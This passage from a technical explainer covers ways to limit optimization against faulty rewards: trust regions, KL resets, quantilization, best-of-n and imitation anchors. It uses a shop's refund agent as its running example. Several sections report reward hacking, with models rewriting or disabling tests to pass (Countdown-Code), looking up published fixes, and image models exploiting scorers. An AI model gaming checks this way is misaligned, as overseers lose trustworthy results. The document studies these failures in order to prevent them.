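The experiments also show that the limit has to be measured from the right policy. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Runs collapsed when each step was measured from the probabilities the training program recomputed, but stayed stable when it was measured from the probabilities that had produced the data. This fits Lambert's account of why long runs with tools fail.

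If a new head spreads its probability evenly over one refusal and 200 refunds, each option has a probability of about 0.5%. A ratio clip at 1.2 stops encouraging increases in a good option's probability once it reaches 0.6%, while a limit of one percentage point lets it reach 1.5%. With the percentage-point limit, the head would learn faster from good refunds and exploits alike, and exploits often begin as rare actions. A ratio clip may be inefficient for rare tokens, but it slows an exploit's early growth.

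DPPO also raised the score from a learned reward model faster and higher than GRPO did. One of the resulting models had a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval, a separate test of answer quality. This suggests the gain did not come only from exploiting the reward model, although AlpacaEval also uses a language model as its judge.

### Early tokens and whole trajectories

The same shift in probability can matter more early in an answer than late, because an early change alters the context for everything after it. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the error bound, the weight of a deviation at token $t$ grows with the number of tokens still to come, $T-t$. In a 1,000-token answer, a deviation at the first token has a weight of 999, and the same deviation at token 900 has a weight of 100.

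The CPPO method therefore sets tighter limits on early tokens and looser ones on late tokens. It also limits the average deviation over the answer so far, so a model that has already drifted is allowed less deviation at the next token. If the permitted average is half the limit on a single token, the bound on the error halves. Across several model sizes, CPPO had the best average scores on three years of a hard mathematics competition.

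The position weights reflect an action's effect on later tokens, not on the shop. For example, the amount in a refund command comes near the end, where the limits are loosest.

A trust region can also accept or reject whole trajectories. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on trajectories that may be several updates old. It averages the drift over a trajectory's tokens and drops the whole trajectory if the average is too high. Dropping single tokens would leave later tokens that the model wrote in response to them. With the same threshold, the version that dropped single tokens had collapsed by update 1,237, while the version that dropped whole trajectories was stable through update 2,160. This doesn't contradict the DPPO results, because the version that collapsed also blocked updates that would have moved the policy back toward the old one.

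The method seemed to prevent a failure like that of the video agent that stopped using its tool. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to solve mathematics problems using a Python tool, the model stopped calling the tool within about 200 steps. With their method, it still made 3.25 calls per attempt around step 600, and its average accuracy was 37.0%, compared with 30.3% for GRPO. But the trust region probably contributed little to these results. When the model was trained with a variant that kept the trust region and learned only from successful attempts, it made no tool calls and reached 9.8% accuracy. And a 30-billion-parameter model trained with a version of the method without the trust region was still using the tool after 1,000 updates.

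### How clipping raises and lowers entropy

The clip has an unintended effect on collapse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the clip's upper limit, which stops the probability of good actions from rising too far, from its lower limit, which stops the probability of bad actions from falling too far.

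The limits' effect on entropy depends on how language models distribute probability. In one test, the most likely token had a probability of at least 90% in 78% of positions before reinforcement learning. A token above about 83% can't rise by a fifth without passing 100%, so an upper limit of 1.2 never restrains it. The upper limit restrains only less likely tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit also acts mainly on unlikely tokens, because they lose a large share of their probability when the leading token gains a little. It raises entropy by protecting them from further cuts.

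To isolate the effect of clipping, the researchers trained models on random rewards, which contain nothing to learn. With both clipping limits at the usual 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, so the constraint alone can narrow a policy.

With real rewards for mathematics, removing the upper limit raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved at least once in 32 tries from 53.5% to 58.5%, but hardly changed its average accuracy. Removing the lower limit reduced that share to 50.2% and average accuracy from 38.0% to 35.6%, though repeated runs varied by several points. Mistral's looser upper limit for *Magistral* follows the same logic. But more entropy does not always help. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up RL* that tightening the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.1 raised entropy but made learning worse.

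A new head would respond differently. Park and colleagues reset a model's weights so that its outputs were close to uniform, then trained it on random rewards, and entropy stayed roughly constant. Adjusting the limits to keep a new head's actions varied may therefore have no effect until the head has begun to favor a few actions.

### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep a KL penalty but let its reference move. The motive is that a frozen reference gets in the way of a policy that is improving. *Scaling Up RL* reports that in long runs the penalty can come to dominate the objective, so updates shrink. The remedy is a reset, which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and clears the optimizer's stored state. (Resets may also act as a form of gradient regularization, by favoring policies whose reward is less sensitive to small changes in their weights.)

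The project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following in eight consecutive stages, with a small KL weight of 0.0001. Late in the first stage, validation scores began to fall, and when the team continued training, the score on programming contests dropped sharply. The team then reset the reference and the optimizer together, keeping the same settings, and scores rose again. It isn't clear which of the two changes helped.

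In the third stage, the model began to repeat its answers without stopping. The team fixed this by penalizing unfinished answers in the reward. Resetting the reference while the model was repeating itself would have made that model the new reference.

The rewards in this project came from programs that checked the answers, so drift had little to exploit. With a faulty reward, every reset makes the penalty weaker. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, show this with the formula for the optimal policy. If training reaches the optimum each time and the reference then resets to it, the policy after $K$ rounds is

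$$\pi^{(K)}(a)\;\propto\;\pi^{(0)}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(a)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is what a single round with a penalty weight of $\beta/K$ would produce.

In the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.25, the model pays 1% of claims without receipts before training and 36% after one round. If the reference is then reset to the trained model, a second round raises the share to 97%, and a third round after another reset raises it to more than 99.9%. The training log would look harmless because it would show only the distance from the current reference, which is 0.9 nats at the end of the second round. The model is by then 4.3 nats from the original reference.

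### Running averages and plain text on flat backgrounds

A running average moves the reference a little at a time. After each update, the reference weights become

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. If the policy keeps moving in one direction at a steady speed, the reference ends up following about $1/(1-\eta)$ updates behind, or 100 updates when $\eta$ is 0.99. From then on the gap stays the same, and so, roughly, does the penalty. A running average therefore limits speed in much the same way as a trust region.

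Zhu and colleagues tested a fast and a slow average on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the same image model that He and colleagues used. This diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. Zhu and colleagues' method, Centered Reward Distillation, starts from the formula for the optimal policy, in which an image's reward equals $\beta$ times its log ratio, $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus $\beta\log Z$. Nobody can compute $Z$ for an image model, but it is the same for every image from one prompt, so subtracting the average over a group of these images from both sides removes it. Training then adjusts the model until the differences between its log ratios and their group average, multiplied by $\beta$, match the differences between the rewards and their group average. Nobody can compute the exact probabilities either, so the method estimates each log ratio by comparing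 how well the model and the reference predict the noise in an image.

The reward was again legible text. With a reference that followed the model quickly, the reward rose faster, but the KL divergence from the original pretrained model became large and highly unstable. The images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well with the program that read the words but lost the rest of the scene. With a slow reference, training was more stable and the images kept their scenes. The evidence is a set of training curves and sample images from a small-scale test, but it shows the collapse clearly.

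A slow average only delays this outcome, so Zhu and colleagues add a separate penalty for departing from the fixed pretrained model. They strengthen it for images with high rewards, where exploitation is most likely. The full method raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and left the score from ImageReward, a model of human preferences, unchanged at 0.87. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, reached a text accuracy of 0.97, but its ImageReward score fell to −0.81. In a related task, adding the fixed penalty to DiffusionNFT reduced the number of blank backgrounds.

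The fixed penalty works because the pretrained model already makes good images. The researchers used its best mode, which follows the prompt more closely, as the reference because anchoring to the weaker mode could have pulled training toward poor images. A randomly initialized action head has no good mode to use as a reference.

### Penalizing only suspicious samples

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, lets the reference move and relies on other reward models for protection. It ranks each image against the rest of its batch by the proxy reward and by each of two auxiliary models, which score aesthetics and human preference. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% on the auxiliary models is suspicious. The KL penalty applies only to the most suspicious 10% or so of images, so the policy can change freely on the rest. The reference resets whenever the divergence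 passes a threshold, and at least every 100 updates. GARDO also gives extra weight to good images that differ from others in their group.

The table shows results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval, which checks whether an image has the right objects, counts, colors and positions. The training did not use HPSv3.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
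| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the extra weight for variety | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The fixed reference protected quality best but slowed learning. GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and lost much less quality, though its HPSv3 score still ended slightly below the starting point. He and colleagues also report good scores for aesthetics and ImageReward, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses the same two models to choose which images to penalize. No reported run used resets without the selective penalty, so the results do not show how much drift the resets alone would have caused.

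A fixed reference can also make it harder for a model to learn skills the reference lacks. The researchers trained the image model to draw up to nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. Training with a strong penalty for departing from the original raised this to 9%, training without a penalty to 28%, and GARDO to 38%. A shop that adds a refund tool also wants its model to go beyond the reference, which has never issued a refund.

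To use GARDO, the shop would need auxiliary models that score refunds and whose errors differ from those of the star rating. A second predictor of customer satisfaction would also give high scores to paying everybody, so it would not flag a false claim. A fraud detector would be more useful, but the shop would have to build one.

Checking the policy before each reset is an easier way to bring in outside knowledge. Moving the reference treats the current policy as good enough to preserve, and staff can test that on, say, 50 claims they know to be false. In the earlier example, the model pays 36% of such claims when the first reset is due, so staff would find about 18 unjustified refunds. The shop could then keep the old reference and repair the reward.

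## Quantilization

Quantilization sets a limit relative to a fixed distribution, unlike a trust region, which moves with the policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her results. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the choices the shop's staff might make. It keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$ of that distribution and picks an action from it at random.

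### The definition and its guarantee

Let $B(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$. Rank the actions by proxy reward and go down the list from the top until their base probabilities add up to $q$. The $q$-quantilizer gives each of these actions the probability

$$Q_q(a)=\frac{B(a)}{q}$$

and gives the rest none. If the last action would push the total past $q$, only the part of its probability that fits counts. With $q=1$ the agent behaves exactly like the base distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that always takes the highest-scoring action with any base probability.

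Suppose that when a claim lacks a receipt, the shop's staff refuse it 90% of the time, offer store credit 9% of the time and pay in full 1% of the time. Customers give their best ratings for payment and their worst for refusal. A 0.1-quantilizer pays 10% of these claims in full and offers credit on the other 90%. A 0.01-quantilizer pays all of them in full.

No action ever becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and the guarantee follows from this. Let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. Then

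$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c]=\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{B(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_B[c].$$

If staff mistakes cost the shop an average of $2 per claim, a 0.1-quantilizer's mistakes cost an average of at most $20 per claim. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are mistakes.

The guarantee also holds no matter how large the proxy's errors are. A glitch that adds ten points to a rating would overwhelm a KL penalty with a weight of 0.25. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so the glitch can move an action to the top of the list but can raise its probability by at most a factor of $1/q$.

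The same cap limits collapse onto a few actions. If no action has a base probability above 1%, a 0.1-quantilizer gives no action more than 10%, so it uses at least ten different actions. Malformed commands become at most ten times as common as in the base distribution. The cap doesn't prevent collapse when one high-scoring action already has a base probability of at least $q$, as full payment does for the 0.01-quantilizer.

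Quantilization has a close mathematical relation to the KL and chi-squared penalties. All three correspond to members of a family called Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,B)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_a P(a)\left(\frac{P(a)}{B(a)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence. At $\alpha=2$ it is $\log(1+\chi^2)$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio $P(a)/B(a)$. Penalizing that largest ratio makes a quantilizer optimal, because the best policy with a given largest ratio multiplies the base probabilities of the top-ranked actions by that ratio and gives the other actions zero probability.

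### Why no other policy does better when the cost is unknown

Suppose the shop's designers know only that the cost is never negative, and they want the guarantee to hold for any such cost. The cost could be 1 for a single action $a$ and 0 for all the others, in which case the guarantee requires $P(a)\le B(a)/q$. Since $a$ could be any action, the cap has to apply to all of them.

A quantilizer gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as these caps allow, so no other policy with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy reward.

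Designers who know more about the cost can do better. If refunds above the purchase price are always mistakes, the shop should remove them from the base distribution. If it suspects that the highest ratings come from glitches, it could discard the top 0.1% of actions and sample from those just below.

### How the factor grows over several decisions

Suppose a customer asks for a refund five days in a row, and a clerk would independently grant each request with a probability of 10%. The chance of five refunds is one in 100,000. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks the options by rating grants every request. Each day it raises the probability of a refund by a factor of ten, which is within its limit, but over five days it raises the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of 100,000. In general, quantilizing $T$ decisions independently allows a factor of

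$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}.$$

This does less damage when costs simply add up. If each refund costs 20 dollars, the expected cost over the five days still rises by a factor of ten, from 10 dollars to 100. But if five refunds in a row to one card cause the card company to suspend the shop's account, the chance of suspension rises from one in 100,000 to a certainty. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

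The shop could quantilize the whole five-day plan at once. With $q=0.1$, no plan would become more than ten times as likely, but the agent would have to rank complete plans, including its responses to whatever customers do next. Alternatively, the shop could quantilize each day's decision separately. Keeping the total factor at ten over five decisions allows $q\approx0.63$ for each, so the agent discards only the worst 37% of its options each time.

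For text, a quantilizer has to select among whole responses rather than individual tokens. Picking each token from the top 90% of the distribution would seem very cautious, yet over 300 tokens it could make a particular response more than ten trillion times as likely.

### Human data, imitation models and uniform choice

The guarantee only limits cost to a multiple of the base distribution's cost, so it is worthless if the base distribution is bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts in, lists where "trusted" distributions come from as one of the questions quantilization leaves open.

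According to MIRI, Taylor suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The shop may have years of refunds that staff issued by hand, and engineers could translate them into the new command. Such records are probably the best source when people did the job before the tool arrived, but they can miss rare disasters. If the shop checks 1,000 past refunds and finds no ruinous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A 0.01-quantilizer could raise that to 30%. For some new actions, such as latent vectors, no human record exists.

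A model that imitates people can fill gaps in the record and supply unlimited samples, but it adds its own errors. In the earlier example, staff never paid claims without receipts, while their imitator paid 1% of them. A 0.01-quantilizer based on this imitator could pay all of them. Engineers could prompt the model to write as an unusually able employee, which would make good actions more common, but they would have to check the prompted model's behavior separately. A small $q$ also favors outputs the model rarely produces, for which it likely had the least data.

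A quantilizer can use a uniform base distribution, which needs no data. On the shop's menu of one refusal and 200 refunds, with ratings that rise with the amount, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the 20 largest refunds. The guarantee still holds, but only relative to a policy that refunds random amounts to nearly everyone, which no shop would accept. The result also depends on how engineers divide and duplicate actions, as it does with an entropy bonus.

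### Randomizing over high-reward states

A uniform choice can still work if the designers know that few of the options are bad. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that see a possibly corrupted reward in each state, or situation. In a corrupted state, the observed reward may be high while the true reward is zero. They prove that no agent can be sure of doing well unless corruption is limited in some way.

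Their quantilizing agent first explores every state. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least a threshold $\delta$, goes there and stays. The bound on its performance requires four assumptions:

- At most $m$ of the $S$ states have corrupted rewards.
- The agent can get from any state to any other.
- It can stay in any state it likes.
- High true rewards are common: with rewards between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of states have a true reward below $\delta$, for every $\delta$.

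Under these assumptions, at least $(1-\delta)S$ states reach the threshold. In the worst case, $m$ of them are corrupted and worth nothing, so the agent's average true reward is at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{m}{(1-\delta)S}\right).$$

The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{m/S}$. The agent's regret, which is how far its average true reward falls short of the best possible, is then at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{m/S}\right)^2.$$

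If 0.1% of states are corrupted, the regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that maximizes the observed reward can have regret close to 1 under the same assumptions. But the bound rises to 0.19 with 1% of states corrupted and 0.53 with 10%.

Randomizing over states differs from randomizing over actions. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and many actions lead to a corrupted state that shows a reward of 1. A softmax policy spends nearly all its time in the corrupted state because so many actions lead there. The quantilizing agent randomizes over states instead, so it chooses the honest state half the time.

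The researchers tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupted tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned to maximize the observed reward. The table gives average true reward over 100 runs.

| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
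| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agents did much better, though their results varied widely between runs because each run depended on which tile the agent picked. With one goal, only the goal and the corrupted tile reach any of the three thresholds, so an even choice between them should average 0.45 at every threshold. But the agents with higher thresholds did far worse, which suggests that the program did not sample evenly. The grid also violates the assumption that high rewards are common, so the bound does not apply to it.

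Everitt and colleagues define a version of quantilization for agents that cannot stay in one rewarding state. It samples among policies that earn their rewards in different states. Its bound can be much weaker, and they call the method impractical because it must estimate the value of every policy.

A limit on corruption is credible for a new tool when errors in the reward are isolated accidents. If one malformed refund command makes the rating form record five stars, that is one bad option among hundreds. But a systematic error can corrupt most of the options. When a customer makes a false claim, all 200 refunds on the shop's menu earn undeserved ratings, and only the refusal is right. The chemistry agent's recall reward had a similar fault. Designers usually wrote the reward before the tool existed, so they should expect errors to be concentrated among the new actions. Exploring every state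 is also a poor idea when it means issuing real refunds.

### Carey's tests against imitation and ordinary training

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines quantilizers that use human demonstrations as their base. He divides what designers want into the proxy reward and an implicit remainder that only the demonstrations convey. The remainder averages at least $-k$ over the demonstrations. If it is never positive, so that the proxy only ever overstates performance, the quantilizer's true performance is at least

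$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{proxy}]-\frac{k}{q}.$$

No other method has a better guarantee in that case. If the remainder has no upper limit, quantilizers lose their advantage. People's actions may do large hidden harm that is offset by large hidden benefits. For example, a clerk's generous refunds may lose money at first and earn it back through customer loyalty. A quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If the remainder has no lower limit either, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

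Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. In Mountain Car, the goal is to drive quickly out of a valley to a finish line, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores forever. People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

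Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved higher true reward than it did. In Hopper, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of $q$ helped little. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

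Part of the reason may be the loss of data, since $q=0.01$ would leave about four games to learn from in Video Pinball. The guarantee also applies to the exact quantilizer, which the trained networks only approximate. The tests support quantilization over unconstrained training on a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer it to copying people when good demonstrations are available.

### Best-of-n and its distance from the base distribution

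The most common practical method related to quantilization is best-of-$n$, in which a model generates $n$ responses and the user sees the one that a scorer ranks highest. This requires no training and no access to the model's probabilities. Approximating a true quantilizer is only slightly harder. The model generates 1,000 responses, and the system picks one at random from the top 100.

Best-of-$n$ has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. The winner is one of the $n$ draws, so its cost can't exceed their total cost, which averages $n$ times the base cost. Best-of-10 and a 0.1-quantilizer therefore both limit expected cost to ten times that of the base distribution. When there are no ties, the quantilizer's choice is on average at the 95th percentile of the base distribution's scores, and the best of ten is at the 91st.

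Best-of-10 stays closer to the base distribution in KL divergence. Let $u$ be a response's percentile by score, as a fraction from 0 to 1. Best-of-$n$ multiplies the probability density at $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ under the new distribution is $-1/n$. If there are no ties, the divergence is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(n\,u^{n-1}\right)\right]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

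Ties can only reduce the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, credits the general bound on this divergence to Beirami and colleagues. For ten responses the bound is 1.4 nats, compared with 2.3 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

A KL divergence that looks small can allow a large change in behavior. The 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text would permit an $n$ of about 60,000, which could raise expected cost by as much as 60,000-fold. Far smaller values of $n$ can also change what the shop does. If the frozen model pays 1% of claims without receipts and customers prefer payment, best-of-10 pays about 10% of them and best-of-100 pays 63%.

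### When best-of-n exploits the scorer

Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs. The scorer gives its two highest scores to outputs that are rare and poor, while the best output, with a true reward of 0.9, ranks third. The table shows the results of applying best-of-$n$ and a quantilizer with $q=1/n$ to this example.

| $n$ | Best-of-$n$: proxy | Best-of-$n$: true | Quantilizer: proxy | Quantilizer: true |
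|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

As selection gets stronger, the true reward first rises because the favored outputs are better than most. It then falls because selection reaches the rare outputs that the scorer overrates. When Wahi moved the scoring error to the most common output, best-of-$n$ lowered the true reward from the start.

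Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as $n$ increases. In their experiments with real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote 12,600 responses to each prompt, and a larger reward model's scores stood in for the true reward. They trained small proxy reward models on up to 80,000 of the larger model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. In some cases the true reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew. In others the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, and it was best not to select at all.

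In an artificial test, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses. Best-of-50 picks from that 5% about 92% of the time. With about 50 or more candidates, a softer rule that sometimes chose lower-scoring ones earned around 10% more true reward than best-of-n, once tuned.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which samples a random number of responses and returns the highest-scoring one. The number of responses is one plus a number drawn from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts. When the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the result is almost the same as the optimal policy under a KL penalty. At equal expected proxy reward, its KL divergence from the base policy exceeds the optimum by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore imitate KL-penalized training without any training, and adjust the strength of the penalty by changing the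 average number of responses. The expected harm is at most that average times the expected harm under the base policy.

HedgeTune, a method for choosing the number of draws, searches for the point where more selection stops raising the true reward. It requires a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. The shop could produce one by having staff review a few hundred proposed refunds before paying any of them.

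How serious the problem is in theory depends on how researchers measure success. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure expected true reward and prove that best-of-$n$ exploits the scorer when $n$ is large. They propose a method that scores responses more pessimistically and does not get worse as $n$ grows. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure how often a judge would prefer the chosen response to one from the base model. By this measure, best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal if the scorer usually ranks pairs of typical responses correctly. They also report that tuned best-of-$n$ mostly did better than the pessimistic method in practice.

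Best-of-$n$ sampling still exploits the scorer when $n$ is too large. Sriraman and Block remove this problem with a variant that penalizes raising a response's probability above a chosen multiple of its probability under the base model. A quantilizer caps the ratio of these two probabilities. Their proofs, like Taylor's, assume that the base model already produces good responses reasonably often.

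### Small fractions, rare actions and lost performance

Choosing $q$ is dangerous because the visible results keep improving as the risk grows. *Embedded Agency* describes a risk setting that seems to improve performance as designers turn it up, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, and hidden costs average 0.005. Lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average score only from 0.95 to 0.995, but raises the largest possible average hidden cost from 0.05 to 0.5. At $q=0.001$, that cost could reach 5, far more than the maximum score of 1 could offset.

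Designers can avoid this by choosing $q$ based on the cost instead of the score. In this example, $q=0.1$ gives the best guaranteed result, 0.90. But they need an estimate of the base distribution's hidden cost, which nobody has for a new tool until people have used it and checked the outcomes.

Quantilization also fails when useful actions are rare in the base distribution. If the frozen model writes a correct refund command once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer can issue correct refunds half the time only if $q$ is 0.0002 or less. The guarantee then allows expected harm up to 5,000 times that of the base distribution, and an exploit that is just as rare but scores higher would be at least as likely as the correct refund. Adding examples of correct refunds to the base distribution works better than shrinking $q$. If correct refunds made up 5% of the base, $q=0.1$ could be enough.

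A quantilizer might also hand its work to something less cautious. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI replies that it will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This protection doesn't extend to ordinary actions with lasting effects. For example, if the frozen model would set the shop's refund rule to "always pay" in 1% of cases, a 0.01-quantilizer may do so every time.

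Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limited optimization on the grounds that it would significantly reduce performance and is unlikely to be a cost-effective way to reduce risk. This judgment is a forecast, since the document also notes that developers have not tested most methods of this kind in frontier systems. Best-of-$n$ is already widely used, which shows that at least one form of limited selection can be worthwhile.

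The loss depends on the task. In a search for a mathematical proof, one attempt in a million may succeed, so an agent that samples from the top 10% will almost always fail. For most refund decisions, a random choice from the better half of what experienced staff would do is probably good enough. The shop would lose little by using a large $q$, provided it has records of what experienced staff did and a score that doesn't rank paying false claims first.

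## Imitation anchors

The shop's records of past refunds can shape the policy during training, as well as supply a base distribution for a quantilizer. An imitation anchor is a starting point, loss or penalty that ties a policy to demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone doing the task well. The shop could collect claims along with the decisions experienced clerks made on them, and use these demonstrations in any of four ways.

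| Anchor | What it needs | What it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training before reinforcement learning | Demonstrations in the new action format | The starting policy only |
| Cloning loss during reinforcement learning | The same, plus a weight or schedule | Behavior in the demonstrated situations, throughout training |
| KL penalty toward a cloned policy | Enough demonstrations for a clone with sensible probabilities wherever the policy goes | Behavior in every situation the policy reaches |
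| Discriminator that rewards resemblance | Samples of good behavior, usually thousands, but no probabilities | The features of an output that the discriminator sees |

Engineers can also freeze a cloned policy and train a small component to steer it.

The first two anchors use the same loss,

$$L_{\mathrm{clone}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of demonstrations, $s$ a situation and $a$ the action that the demonstrator took. Minimizing this loss is called behavioral cloning, and the result is a clone. The average covers only situations that some clerk faced, so the loss has no direct effect anywhere else. A KL penalty toward the clone applies everywhere, but in unfamiliar situations the clone is guessing.

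### Warm-up and the collapse into empty calls

Warm-up, or supervised training before reinforcement learning, mainly helps prevent collapse. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* describes what can happen without it. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on 300 tasks that each require several tool calls over a conversation. An attempt earned one point if the whole interaction was correct and zero otherwise.

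These models use control tokens to mark the start and end of a tool call and the end of their turn. In the Qwen2.5 run, reinforcement learning made some of these tokens far too likely. Fragments of tool-call markup first appeared inside ordinary replies. Later, almost every output was an empty tool call, with an opening marker followed immediately by the end of the turn. The average score fell from 3.5% to zero. The run's KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so even a divergence of 100 nats added a penalty of only 0.01 points.

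The collapsed model could still use tools. It scored 24.75% on ACEBench, a separate test with unfamiliar tools and its own call format, compared with 26% before training. But it scored zero when the same test used the format it had trained on.

Warm-up on correct solutions prevented this collapse in Qwen2.5. Supervised training alone raised its score to 16.75%, and reinforcement learning then added only half a point. In Qwen3, supervised training raised the score from 12.5% to 20%, but the model then collapsed during reinforcement learning and its score fell to zero. The researchers blame a format mismatch, because the prompts in reinforcement learning contained an empty reasoning block that the supervised examples lacked. A shop that writes demonstrations for its refund command should therefore copy the exact layout the model will see later.

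### Demonstrations that teach the exploit

Warm-up can make exploitation more likely if some demonstrations are bad. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a task to measure this. The model receives several numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that reaches the target. It returns one file with its solution and another with the program that tests that solution, so it can earn the reward honestly or cheat by rewriting the test or changing the target.

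Only two of eight models learned to cheat when trained on this task without a warm-up. The researchers then built a warm-up set from solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, that passed the test. Cheating solutions also pass, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were hacks. After this warm-up, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, learned to cheat in 96% of attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

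The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. The warmed-up Qwen2.5-7B almost always disabled the test, which o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without demonstrations, changed the target instead.

Filtering demonstrations by the proxy reward doesn't remove exploits, because exploits score well. Someone has to check the decisions directly. If the shop kept only conversations with five-star ratings, it would keep conversations in which a clerk gave in to a false claim and drop many correct refusals.

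Developers can also turn a model's exploits into training examples. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that a model trained on coding tasks tended to look up published fixes instead of working them out. Its developers had the model reconsider the faulty step in such cases and continue properly, then added the corrected versions to the training data used before reinforcement learning. They say this improved the model's alignment, but they also screened the training tasks and audited the runs.

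### Mixing supervision into reinforcement learning

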